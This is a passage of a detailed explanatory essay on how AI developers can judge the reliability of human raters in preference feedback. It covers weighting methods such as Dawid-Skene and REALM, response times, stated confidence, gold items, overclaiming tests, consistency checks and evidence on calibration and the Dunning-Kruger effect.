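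The other tests used five sets of multiple-choice questions and simulated raters. In the hardest case, one simulated rater was right 90% of the time and two were right only 10% of the time. On a set of science questions with four options and three labels per question, Dawid and Skene's method left the model with 19.4% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, because the two bad raters determined the consensus. REALM reached 56.6%. A likely reason is that the model could already answer some science questions before this training, so the good rater's labels matched its predictions better.

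That would help less against raters who all favour polished answers. The simulated raters' mistakes fell on random options or followed the order of the options on the list, which is hard for a language model to learn from the text of a question. A preference for polish is probably much easier to learn, and a model that learned it would give high expertise values to the raters who shared it.

REALM's expertise estimates are also less accurate when there are only two options, as in a preference pair. On a two-option set of questions about everyday physics, REALM gave the rater who was right 90% of the time an expertise value of 0.28. The correct value was 0.8, which is lower than the rater's accuracy because the formula accounts for random picks being right half the time. A value of 0.28 corresponds to being right 64% of the time. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that with two options the formula's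 two parts are hard to tell apart. REALM still ranked the raters correctly, and the table shows gains on both of the real two-option tasks. The estimates may therefore be good enough for training a model but not for deciding which rater can be trusted with medical questions. The researchers did not test REALM on preference pairs or on any model with more than 780 million parameters.

### Raters who are good at some things

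A single reliability score poorly describes a rater who judges poems well but drug doses badly. One version of REALM gives each rater a separate expertise value for each subject, which requires the developer to record each item's subject. In a simulation with three raters, each reliable in only one of three sets of questions, this version raised the largest model's accuracy from 54.9% to 61.4%, compared with 64.8% when training on correct labels.

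Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, describe the same difficulty for preference comparisons. They add a factor β to the Bradley-Terry formula, which depends on both the rater and the pair:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\big(\beta(A,B)\,(r_A - r_B)\big)$$

In the painkiller pair, the reward model scored the right answer at 1 and the wrong one at 0. A rater has a 73% chance of picking the right answer at β = 1 and about a 52% chance at β = 0.1. If the rater picked the wrong answer and the developer knew that β was 0.1, training would adjust the two scores only about a fourteenth as strongly as it would at β = 1.

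In the experiments, four simulated teachers with different specialities compared attempts at two simple control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk. When the software sent each comparison to the teacher with the highest β instead of a random one, the average final score rose from 396 to 756 on the first task and from 259 to 890 on the second. (Scores on the pole task varied widely across the five runs.) But the software had access to every teacher's β. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that developers don't have this information about real people, so the results mostly show how much the information would help, not how to get it. Some comparisons also fell outside every teacher's speciality. Weighting can't help with those, because every available rating should get a weight close to zero.

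### Weighting real preference pairs

Huang, Zong and colleagues applied Dawid and Skene's method to real preference pairs in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026). Their main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, some of them experts in a relevant field. Each person could prefer either response or call a tie. The method infers the most likely true preference for each pair, and each rater's reliability is their average accuracy across the three possible answers.

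Each pair then gets a training weight that depends on how far the reliable raters agree. If *P* is the share of votes for A, with each vote weighted by reliability and ties left out, the weight is

$$\tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda} + 1\right), \qquad H = -P\log_2 P - (1-P)\log_2(1-P)$$

*H* is the entropy of the vote, which is 0 when all raters agree and 1 when they split evenly. λ controls how sharply the weight rises with agreement. With five equally reliable raters and λ = 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a pair with a three-to-two vote gets 0.51, which is still more than half as much.

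The researchers used the weighted pairs to train two small language models, mostly with methods that skip the reward model and train on preferences directly. With the most common of these methods, direct preference optimisation, they raised the win rate of Meta's Llama 3 8B against an older GPT-4 model from 35.6% to 38.3% on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, after adjusting for length. On the harder Arena-Hard benchmark, its win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The same change lowered the Arena-Hard score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B from 78.2% to 77.1%. Some gains with another training method were much larger.

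Most of Llama's improvement came from inferring better labels, since it still scored 37.5% on AlpacaEval 2 without the weights. Part of that inference was identifying ties, which are left out of training. When every vote counted equally, 12% of MultiPref pairs were ties. The new method raised this to 29%, and therefore excluded more pairs from training, although it was meant to make use of every rating.

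"Reliable" here means close to the inferred consensus on which response is more helpful. Nobody checked the answers against known facts, so a lone pharmacist among laypeople could get a low score. The lowest scores in MultiPref mostly belonged to people who had rated too few items for the method to estimate their reliability. A developer would have the same problem with new raters, or with a rater who sees a medical question once a week.

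### Response time

The time raters take to choose reveals something about their preferences, and it is easy to record. Psychologists often describe a choice between two options with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up gradually. The evidence drifts toward the option the person likes better, with some random noise, and the person chooses when it reaches a threshold on either side. A strong preference makes the drift faster, so the choice comes sooner.

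Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a version in which the drift equals the reward gap *r* between the two options. With the threshold set at 1,

$$P(\text{choose A}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2r}}, \qquad \text{average time} = \frac{\tanh r}{r}$$

Without the times, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap doubled. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, dividing the average choice by the average time gives the gap, *r*. Times are most useful when preferences are strong. People choose A 98.2% of the time at a gap of 2 and 99.8% of the time at a gap of 3, so it would take a great many choices to tell the two gaps apart. The average time, however, falls by almost a third, from 0.48 to 0.33.

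In experiments with image preferences, Sawarni and colleagues estimated rewards much more accurately by using response times. The images and prompts were real, but software generated all the choices and times from the drift-diffusion formula, so the experiments did not test whether people behave as the formula predicts. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the approach to raters with differing preferences and test it on real decisions by 98 people, who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. Estimates that used response times were slightly closer to the group's average preferences than estimates from choices alone. But neither sum is the correct choice, so the result is weak evidence about raters who may be wrong.

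So far, response time has not helped measure the strength of raters' preferences in real ratings of AI outputs. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) compares each rater's times only with that rater's other times, so that slow readers don't appear to have weak preferences. With simulated raters, this method matched the performance of standard training with 61% to 83% as much data. On MultiPref, a dataset of real ratings, the times did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because the recorded times included filling in reasons and other details. Agreement among raters worked better on the same data, adding 3 points to the reward model's score on a separate benchmark.

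A simpler rating form might fix the problem with the recorded times, but it would not show whether a quick rater was right, because the drift in the model reflects what the rater believes. If a pharmacist recognises the wrong dose in five seconds and a layperson is persuaded by confident prose just as quickly, both appear to have strong preferences. A careful layperson who spends ten minutes looking up the dose appears to have almost no preference, although that rating may be more reliable than a guess or a first impression.

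Quick answers can also come from raters who have given up. UK AISI's research agenda notes that it is best to decide quickly when a choice is either very easy or very hard, because more thought helps little in either case. It asks whether people do this when they judge AI outputs. If they do, some of the fastest ratings will come from people who know the answer and others from people who have no hope of finding it. Another difficulty is that Echenique and colleagues assume all raters need the same amount of evidence before they choose. They acknowledge that caution may vary between raters and over time, and halving the time allowed for a task would probably change it.

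### Stated confidence

Developers could also ask raters how sure they are and weight their answers by their confidence. UK AISI lists this among its open questions, along with whether to pool the confidence-weighted ratings of several people. Both questions concern cases where an output is good or bad as a matter of fact and the AI model knows more about the task than its raters do.

Some evidence from real raters shows small effects. MultiPref's raters recorded their confidence, and Huang and colleagues removed the least confident ratings before training. Llama's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 35.6% to 36.1% with the adjustment for length, but fell from 39.5% to 38.7% without it. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 43.7% to 45.2%. Kaufmann and colleagues used a related signal, whether raters called their preference slight or clear, and gained 0.6 points, which could easily have been chance. A clear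 preference is also not quite the same as confidence, because a rater may think one answer is far better if the dose it gives is right, but have little idea whether it is.

A more striking result comes from Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, but their annotators were small AI models, not people. They trained a model with at most half a billion parameters on 30% of a set of human preference labels and had it label the rest. They then trained a larger model on the new labels, giving each pair the weight

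$$C = 2\left(\sigma(s_{\text{chosen}} - s_{\text{rejected}}) - 0.5\right)$$

where *s* is the small model's score for a response. A gap of 0.1 between the scores gives a weight of 0.05, and a gap of 3 gives 0.91. Across two families of models and three training methods, this raised average scores by about 2 to 6 points compared with training on people's labels for the same pairs. The small models agreed with the human labels only 63% to 69% of the time, so confidence weights can apparently make mediocre labels quite useful.

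Weighting by confidence may not help in the same way with human ratings. A small model computes every score by the same procedure, so its confidence can be compared across pairs, whereas one person's "fairly sure" may be another's "certain". Afzali and colleagues didn't weight the human labels in their comparison by confidence, so their experiment doesn't show what effect that would have. They also measured success with another AI model's scores and ran each experiment once. A small model trained on human labels could also learn the raters' shared mistakes and repeat them with high confidence.

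Weighting by confidence also requires raters to judge their confidence more accurately than abstaining does, because a weight depends on the exact number they give and not just on which side of a threshold it falls. Using Ben's stated confidence, the formula for the best weight gives 2.9 for the pairs he called 95% sure and 1.7 for those he called 85% sure. He was right on 90% of the first group and half of the second, so the correct weights are 2.2 and zero. The developer can find this out only by testing him on gold items.

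## The case for testing raters from outside instead of asking them

An option to abstain helps only if the rater notices a reason to use it. A rater who is sure of the wrong dose will not click "I can't judge" or report low confidence, so neither a skip button nor a confidence weight catches the mistake. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in 1999 that people who know little about a task usually fail to notice their mistakes. Gizmodo quotes their explanation that "their incompetence robs them of the ability to realise it."

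Suppose 20 raters out of 100 cannot judge medical answers, and only half of them realise it. The ten who realise it can skip the medical items or mark their answers as guesses. The other ten keep rating, and their labels look the same as a pharmacist's. To find them, a developer has to test how well they judge medical answers.

### Gold items and planted errors

Gold items are the most direct test. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a good gold item. Its answer must be certain, because a rater who gets a disputed item "wrong" may only hold a different opinion. It must also look like the other items, or raters will take care over the gold items and rush the rest.

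The experiment had 90 participants from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Each person compared nine pairs of AI responses and picked the safer response. Two of the nine pairs were gold items, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the basic pay. For 45 people, the gold items looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two items with an added line telling them which response to select, a common attention check in surveys.

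People who passed the disguised gold items got 92.2% of the other items right, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With the obvious checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Disguised items therefore separated good raters from bad ones somewhat better, but the evidence is weak because there were only seven other items, so a gap of 11 points is less than one item per person.

These gold items were also easy. Liu, Cai and colleagues used a reward model to choose the pairs whose answers it was most certain about. This is cheap, and on most of the six public datasets they examined, the model agreed with the existing labels on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. But in one of the chosen pairs, a user asks how to make an ex feel bad on social media, and one response advises against it while the other gives tips. A rater who fails that item probably isn't reading,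 but one who passes it may still be unable to tell whether a dose is right.

Testing raters' competence requires gold items as hard as their real work. The developer can make them by planting errors, for example by changing one fact in a medical answer that a pharmacist has approved, then checking whether raters notice. The planted errors should resemble the AI model's own mistakes. If the planted errors are tenfold overdoses but the model tends to overlook drug interactions, raters can pass the test and still miss the interactions. The developer also needs to include unaltered approved answers, because otherwise a rater who objects to everything will get full marks.

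Measuring one rater's accuracy takes many gold items. A rater who gets 14 out of 20 right has a true accuracy between about 48% and 85%, at 95% confidence. With 70 right out of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 78%. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold items, or up to a hundred. A developer who wants separate scores for medicine, law, code, mathematics and chemistry would need that many for each. A small pool also makes cheating easier, because raters who compare notes can learn to recognise repeated items.

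The answer key may be wrong too. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for errors in the answer keys of seven tests for AI models, using the responses of 114 models. Stronger models should match a correct key more often than weaker ones, so an item is suspect when they match it less often. Another AI model, which weighed several strong models' assessments, judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had the wrong answer marked as correct. Some errors had passed unchanged from older datasets into newer ones. In one key, the preferred answer claimed that women are expected to take the lead in Japanese business meetings.

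The same check would work on raters. If a developer's best raters fail a gold item more often than its worst raters do, the developer should review the item's answer key before penalising anyone.

### Claims to know things that do not exist

In another test, called the overclaiming technique, psychologists ask people how familiar they are with a list of terms, some of which are made up. The test needs no specialist to write the answers, because nobody could know the made-up terms.

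Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, used invented terms to study people who think of themselves as knowledgeable. In their first experiment, 100 people rated their knowledge of personal finance in general and then of 15 financial terms, of which twelve were real, such as "home equity", and three were invented, such as "pre-rated stocks". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms. A follow-up also tested people's actual financial knowledge and found the same pattern regardless of how much they knew. The effect was specific to the subject, so people who felt knowledgeable about biology overclaimed in biology. It persisted when the researchers warned people that some terms were fake, which suggests that people were not just trying to look clever.

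In the last experiment that MindBlog's *Overclaiming* (2015) reports, some people took an easy geography quiz and others a hard one. The easy quiz made people more likely to claim familiarity with places that don't exist. Similarly, passing a simple qualifying test may make new raters more confident about items they can't judge.

Scoring has to take real terms into account, or people who deny knowing anything will look best. *Bible Overclaiming and Intimate Partner Violence* describes a 36-item questionnaire that mixes real biblical names and events with fakes such as "The Journey of Aruk". Its score, *d′*, measures how well a person tells the two apart:

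$$d' = z(\text{share of real items claimed}) - z(\text{share of fake items claimed})$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, with 50% at zero. Someone who claims to know 80% of the real terms and 10% of the fakes scores 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. Someone who claims to know 95% of the real terms and 60% of the fakes scores 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39, despite claiming to know more of the real ones.

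Raters can be tested with a question about an invented drug and two fluent answers that describe its side effects. A rater who confidently prefers one answer has judged how well it is written. Raters can pass only if the form includes a "cannot judge" button. Specialists should get these questions too, because experts can find it hard to recognise when they are out of their depth, according to the British Psychological Society's summary of the research.

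The technique measures what people claim to recognise, which is different from how accurately they rate answers. A person can recognise every drug on a list and still not know the doses. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* found only a medium-sized correlation between overclaiming and confidence, and suggests that overclaiming may not be the same as overconfidence. Overclaiming also failed to predict people's appetite for risk, which the researchers had expected it to do if it were a form of overconfidence. A high score is a reason to give a rater more gold items in that subject, but probably not to drop the rater.

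### Repeating, swapping and rewording

A developer can also compare a rater's answers with one another. Showing the same item twice reveals answers the rater had little basis for. Swapping the positions of two responses reveals raters who tend to choose the one on the left. Rewording an item without changing its meaning shows whether the rater is responding to its substance.

Ghafouri and colleagues, who found the greeting rated at 10, 50 and 100, looked for such contradictions in two existing datasets. In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' replies, one person gave the same accurate explanation of the rules for burying a geocache 89 points on one occasion and 15 on another. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful requests to an AI model were. One rater gave 100 points to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but zero to a request for a plan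 to maximise the reactor's power by adjusting boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

The researchers attribute the second contradiction to surface wording, but it could also come from a gap in knowledge. The second request sounds like ordinary engineering, and a rater has to know a little about reactors to see that it amounts to the same thing as the first. Rewording may therefore be the consistency check that best detects missing expertise. In PluriHarms, raters' scores for equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time, though this figure comes from only three pairs of requests.

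Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent raters change the overall result. According to their abstract, filtering them out flipped the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on the 100-point scale. Their detailed results show smaller effects. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of raters, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about 6 or 7 points. The verdicts come from simulated panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of only consistent raters reached a different verdict on 17 requests, and panels of only inconsistent raters did so on 11. PluriHarms has 150 requests, so the 18.6% appears to combine both counts. Removing the inconsistent raters would then flip the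 verdict on only 11% of requests.

Their measure of inconsistency divides the spread of a rater's scores within one theme, such as privacy, by the spread that the same rater's scores would have on a random set of requests. It also doesn't use repeated items, so a rater who sees that some privacy requests are trivial and others serious can look inconsistent. The more consistent raters were stricter about harm, but that doesn't mean they were right.

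In the paper, the researchers tried to predict raters' inconsistency from their age, education, income, politics, religion, psychological traits and other characteristics, but these explained almost none of it. The theme of the request accounted for more than four times as much of the variation as the identity of the rater. This favours checking by item over screening people in advance, because the same person can be steady on one subject and erratic on another. However, the researchers did not include knowledge of the subject among the traits, and most judgments of harm have no factual answer, so the result does not rule out that a pharmacist is better than other people at checking doses.

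Having raters label some items twice costs little. In Ghafouri and colleagues' example, five raters label 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with at least 20 other items in between so that raters don't just remember their answers. Repeats on a different day are better. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that long periods of stressful work could shift raters' preferences, and could shift many raters the same way, but they present no data. If they are right, neither a repeat an hour later nor a comparison with a colleague under the same pressure would reveal the shift.

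Consistency checks cannot show that an answer is correct. A rater who always chooses the more polished response will agree with themselves every time, even when the two responses swap positions. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater can also be perfectly consistent while taking "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "supportive."

### Comparison with experts

Developers commonly have an expert re-rate a sample of each rater's work and count how often the two agree. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate how large the sample must be. In their model, a rater judges a share η of the items carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. If careful raters choose response A with probability *p* and the expert chooses it with probability $p_e$, then

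$$P(\text{rater and expert agree}) = \frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad c = 4\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Suppose both probabilities are 70% on every item, as they might be for two decent poems. Then *c* is 0.16. A rater who is always careful agrees with the expert only 58% of the time, and one who always tosses a coin agrees 50% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error either way would take about 400 items. If both probabilities are 95%, the careful rater agrees 90.5% of the time, and about ten items are enough.

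In three of the four real datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, most choices were close, and an expert would have to check roughly 100 to 500 items per rater. The researchers point out that a company able to pay for this could have the experts do the rating instead, and that someone would then have to assess the experts. Fewer checks are needed for items with a factual answer, where a competent rater and a specialist should nearly always agree.

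They propose repeating items instead. If a careful rater gives the same answer 95% of the time on a second viewing, then a rater who does so 86% of the time is being careful on about 80% of items. In their calculations, this often takes fewer items than an expert would need. But the model assumes that every judgment is either careful or a coin toss, so it doesn't account for a careful rater who doesn't know the subject, and it would classify the rater who prefers polished prose as fully committed.

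Liu, Wang and colleagues also study how to tie pay to the results. One scheme pays a fixed bonus to anyone who passes a threshold, and another pays in proportion to the rater's average score. Under both, the developer loses something because it can't observe quality directly, but the loss shrinks as it checks more items. Going from 100 checked items to 400 reduces the loss to about 44% of its former size under the fixed bonus and to 25% under proportional pay. A fixed bonus gives raters an incentive to do just enough to pass, and a more precise test lets them aim closer to the threshold. However, Liu, Cai and colleagues note that a threshold gives the developer firmer control over the minimum effort.

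Both schemes reward effort, but effort helps a rater who doesn't know the subject only if there is time to look things up. If raters can't skip items, pay that depends on monitoring penalises them for items they should never have received. Shah and Zhou's bonus avoids this by leaving a rater's earnings unchanged after a skip.

### What raters actually read

Monitoring can also cover how a rater reached an answer. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs so that 300 raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three people rated each pair, and the software recorded which words they uncovered and for how long.

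Raters often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. If the last sentence gives a wrong dose and the rater never uncovered that sentence, the developer knows the rating isn't evidence about the dose, however confident the rater was.

The traces are less useful for judging quality in general. Raters who agreed with each other had read 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had read 57%. Raters weren't expected to linger on words like "the". Those who agreed reread more, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more and read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. The researchers interpret the back-and-forth as indecision. If so, it could be used to flag items for a specialist even when the rater reports no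 doubt.

But raters can agree and still be wrong, and de Langis and colleagues had no known answers to compare the ratings with. A layperson can read every word of an answer about bladder cancer, reread the better-written one and confidently choose it. The blurring also slows people down, which matters when a rater has 15 minutes for a task.

### An answer more popular than people expect

When most of a panel shares the same mistake, majority voting and methods that estimate reliability from agreement both confirm it. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a way to detect some of these mistakes without an answer key. Each person says which answer is right and predicts what share of other people will choose each answer. The method then selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

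Suppose 100 people judge the painkiller pair. Thirty choose A, which has the right dose, and 70 choose the more polished B. Those who chose A know that B is persuasive and predict, on average, that 25% will choose A. Those who chose B see little reason for anyone to disagree and predict, on average, 13%. The average prediction for A across all 100 people is 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 13, or about 17%. The actual share is higher, at 30%, so A is "surprisingly popular" and the method selects it over the majority's choice.

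The method relies on the right answer getting more votes than people predict. For example, say 30% of people would choose A if A were right, but only 5% would if B were right. Nobody is certain which is right, so each person predicts a share for A somewhere between 5% and 30%. A's actual share is 30% if A is right, which is above all those predictions, and 5% if B is right, which is below them. The argument assumes that people know roughly how others would vote in each case, and that an answer gets more votes when it is right than when it is wrong.

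Prelec and colleagues tested the method on questions about US state capitals and general knowledge, dermatologists' judgments of skin lesions, and the prices of artworks. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, for instance, but those who know it is Harrisburg also tend to know that others get it wrong. The method made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

The main obstacle for a developer is the number of raters the method requires. With three raters per pair, one vote moves the result by 33 percentage points, far more than the difference between actual and predicted vote shares. Some of the panel must also know the answer, or there is no informed minority for the method to find. The method may be more useful for choosing raters than for settling individual items. A developer could give a few hundred people the same test set once, then send difficult medical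 items to those who repeatedly chose the surprisingly popular answer.

### Whether confidence follows polish

Self-reports cannot catch the mistakes that raters make confidently because they rely on the wrong cues. A developer can look for these mistakes by keeping the facts of an answer fixed and varying its polish. For example, a specialist supplies a right and a wrong answer to each of a set of medical questions, and a writer produces a plain and a polished version of each answer. Raters then compare a right answer with a wrong one, with the right answer polished and the wrong one plain in half of the pairs, and the reverse in the rest. They say which answer is more accurate and how confident they are. The question must be about accuracy alone, since raters can reasonably prefer good prose when asked which answer is better overall.

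Suppose that a rater knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and, on the others, picks the polished version with probability *q*. Their accuracy is then

$$a_{\text{with}} = k + (1-k)\,q, \qquad a_{\text{against}} = k + (1-k)(1-q)$$

when polish is on the side of the right answer and the wrong one, respectively. Adding the two gives $k = a_{\text{with}} + a_{\text{against}} - 1$. Here are three imaginary raters:

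| Rater | Accuracy when the right answer is polished | Accuracy when the wrong answer is polished | Average confidence | Estimated *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 96% | 90% | 92% | 86% |
| Dev | 58% | 52% | 55% | 10% |
| Eva | 90% | 20% | 85% | 10% |

Dev and Eva know equally little, and both get 55% right overall, so ordinary gold items would not distinguish them. Dev is aware of the problem and will use a skip button, but Eva will not. When the wrong answer is the polished one, she is wrong four times out of five. She chooses the polished answer on 89% of the questions she can't answer, which also makes her look consistent on repeated items. If the right answers to the gold items happened to be mostly polished, she would look like an expert. With 50 pairs of each kind, Eva's 70-point gap in accuracy between the two kinds is far too large to be due to chance, although the estimate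 of *k* could be off by 14 points either way.

Some evidence suggests that many raters resemble Eva. Land and Bikel cite several studies in which preference labels reflected factual accuracy too little and surface features too much. In one of them, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had AI models write more and less assertive answers, and found that assertiveness distorted how many factual errors people perceived.

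The two versions of a response are hard to write well. Land and Bikel describe RM-Bench, a test for reward models that pairs a short correct response with a detailed one containing a deliberate flaw. In some pairs, the short response omits so much that the flawed one is arguably better, which makes the answer key wrong. Polish must therefore be limited to order, tone and layout, and both versions must include every fact.

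### Subjects without an answer key

Gold items, planted errors and the polish test all depend on someone who knows the right answer. For drug doses, the obstacle is the cost of hiring that person. For code, a developer can sometimes run the program instead of asking a specialist. But when therapists disagree because they follow different clinical philosophies, a gold item only measures whether a rater shares its author's philosophy. And for questions at the limits of specialists' knowledge, where independent human judgment would be most valuable, there may be nobody who can write the answer key.

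Test scores are also averages. Carla's results are a good reason to send her medical questions, but she still gets about 7% of them wrong, and her score doesn't show which ones. Dividing medicine into narrower subjects would help a little, but each subject would need another hundred gold items. To pick out the individual ratings that need a second opinion, the developer needs information about each item, and the easiest way to get it is to have Carla report when she is unsure.

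## Whether raters and experts know what they cannot judge

If Carla is to report when she is unsure, the developer needs to know how reliable those reports are. Most of the evidence comes from students answering general-knowledge questions, crowdworkers solving logic problems and doctors diagnosing written cases. Studies of people judging AI outputs are newer and mostly smaller. Many studies measure only calibration and don't show whether people's confidence has any sensitivity, meaning whether it is higher when they are right than when they are wrong.

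### The hard-easy effect

People who take general-knowledge tests are usually too sure of their answers. In typical figures from Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), answers that people call 70% likely to be right are right about 60% of the time, those they call 90% likely are right about 75% of the time, and those they call certain are right about 80% of the time. People were sure enough of the answers they called certain to bet money on them.

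People's confidence in their answers is poorly calibrated in these studies, but they are right more often when they feel surer, so a developer can adjust for the miscalibration. Raters who fit these figures would need to feel about 83% sure to reach the earlier threshold of a 70% chance of being right. No level of confidence would reach the 88% threshold for the medical dose, because even the "certain" answers are right only 80% of the time.

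People are most overconfident on hard questions and tend to be underconfident on very easy ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described this hard-easy effect in 1977. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) worked out the conditions that produce it and concluded that all types of judges will nearly always show it. If so, finding the effect in a group of raters tells us little about them, even though it seems to imply that they will judge items they should abstain on or escalate.

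Some arithmetic shows why the effect is hard to avoid. Overconfidence on a set of questions is average confidence minus the percentage answered correctly. Suppose that, from one set to another, confidence rises by *b* points for each one-point rise in accuracy. Overconfidence then changes by *b* − 1 points, so it shrinks as questions get easier whenever *b* is below 1. The slope is

$$b = r\,\frac{s_c}{s_a}$$

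where *r* is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across the sets, and $s_c$ and $s_a$ measure how widely confidence and accuracy vary. Since *r* cannot exceed 1, *b* can reach 1 only if confidence varies at least as widely as accuracy does.

Suppose a rater gets 60% of a hard batch right and is 70% sure on average, then gets 90% of an easy batch right and is 85% sure. This rater is overconfident by 10 points on the hard batch and underconfident by 5 on the easy one, but can still tell which batch is harder. Here *b*, the slope of confidence against accuracy, is 0.5. If *b* were 0, the rater would feel equally sure about both batches, and a developer could not use that confidence to decide which one needs a specialist. How steeply raters' confidence rises with their accuracy therefore matters more than whether they show the hard-easy effect.

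### The Dunning-Kruger effect

Kruger and Dunning's claim is about people who are bad at a task, whether the task is easy or hard. They ran four studies with 350 undergraduates at Cornell University, as Gadiraju (2017) recounts in *It's Getting Crowded! Improving the Effectiveness of Microtask Crowdsourcing*. Students who scored in the bottom quarter thought they had done far better than they had, and students in the top quarter slightly underestimated their standing. Kruger and Dunning argue that checking a piece of work takes the same skill as doing it, so someone who can't solve a maths problem also can't tell whether their solution is right. They think the top students underestimated themselves because they found the questions easy and assumed that everyone else did too.

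Critics reply that much of the pattern is a statistical artefact. It can arise from two ordinary facts, that people's estimates of their own skill are vague and that most people think they are above average. Imagine that everyone estimates their percentile rank on a test by the same rule:

$$\text{estimate} = 65 + 0.2 \times (\text{actual rank} - 50)$$

The bottom quarter have an average rank of 12.5 but put themselves at 57.5, 45 points too high. The top quarter have an average rank of 87.5 but put themselves at 72.5, 15 points too low. This reproduces the well-known pattern even though everyone has the same self-knowledge. Luck on the test adds to the effect. People in the bottom quarter have had worse luck than average, so an honest estimate of their usual level will look too high compared with their score that day.

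Defenders of the original explanation have responded with further experiments, and Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, describes the interpretation as still debated. Both sides accept that people's estimates of their own performance follow their actual performance only loosely, and that most of the lowest performers do not know they are among the lowest. If a developer asks new raters whether they are good at medicine, the answers will be a poor guide to their ability, whichever side is right about the cause.

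The debate has limited bearing on abstaining, because Kruger and Dunning's subjects estimated their overall score or rank, while a rater deciding whether to skip has to judge a single item. Ben overestimated his accuracy by 20 points but could still tell his better ratings from his worse ones.

### Paid crowdworkers

Gadiraju repeated the test with people whose circumstances are closer to raters'. Workers on CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing platform, answered 15 logic questions and then guessed how many they had got right. The test had eight versions, from fifth-grade to twelfth-grade level, and 250 people took each one. Excluding people who failed attention checks left 1,732 workers. Average scores fell from 78% on the easiest version to 29% on the hardest.

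On the easiest version, the bottom quarter of workers overestimated their scores by about 13 points and the top quarter underestimated theirs by about 4. Across all eight versions, the bottom quarter overestimated their ability and performance by an average of 30 points. The statistical objection applies to these comparisons because Gadiraju grouped people by their scores on the same test they were estimating. It does not explain why the best workers gradually came to overestimate themselves as the questions got harder. Raters who can tell how well they do on ordinary work may lose that ability when a developer gives them work beyond their level.

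Workers' guesses about their own scores were nevertheless useful for selecting people. In a second part of the research, 300 workers classified five tweets as positive, negative or neutral and guessed their score. Of these, 110 got at least four right, and 70 of the 110 also guessed their score to within one point. Gadiraju invited those 70 to classify another 30 tweets, and the 50 who accepted got about 94% right. A separate group of 50, selected only by their scores on the same five tweets, got about 78% right. The two groups had done almost equally well on the screening test, averaging 4.4 and 4.3 out of 5.

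One weakness is that the first group had to come back for the main task, which probably selected for diligence. Gadiraju acknowledges this but thinks the difference is too large for it to matter. Also, the second screening condition could not have removed any overconfident workers. Nobody who gets four or five out of five can overestimate their score by more than one, so the 40 people it excluded must all have underestimated their score by at least two. Some of them may have guessed answers correctly and known they were guessing.

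The other trial avoided the problem of people coming back. A hundred workers checked online car advertisements for discrepancies, such as visible damage that the seller had not mentioned. They answered nine questions, guessed their score, and went straight on to ten more advertisements. The 64 who scored at least 70% on the first questions averaged 84% on the rest. Of these, the 49 who had also guessed their score to within one point averaged almost 90%, which implies that the other 15 averaged only about 66%. A developer could easily add such a question to a qualifying test, but it would only help to choose raters, not to identify the items on which a chosen rater needs help.

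### Doctors and requests for help

Doctors have far more training than most raters, and they can already escalate by ordering a test, asking a colleague or referring the patient. *Bold and Wrong*, from CRICO, the insurer of Harvard's medical institutions, describes a 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues. In it, 118 general internists each diagnosed four written cases, some easier and some harder, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4.

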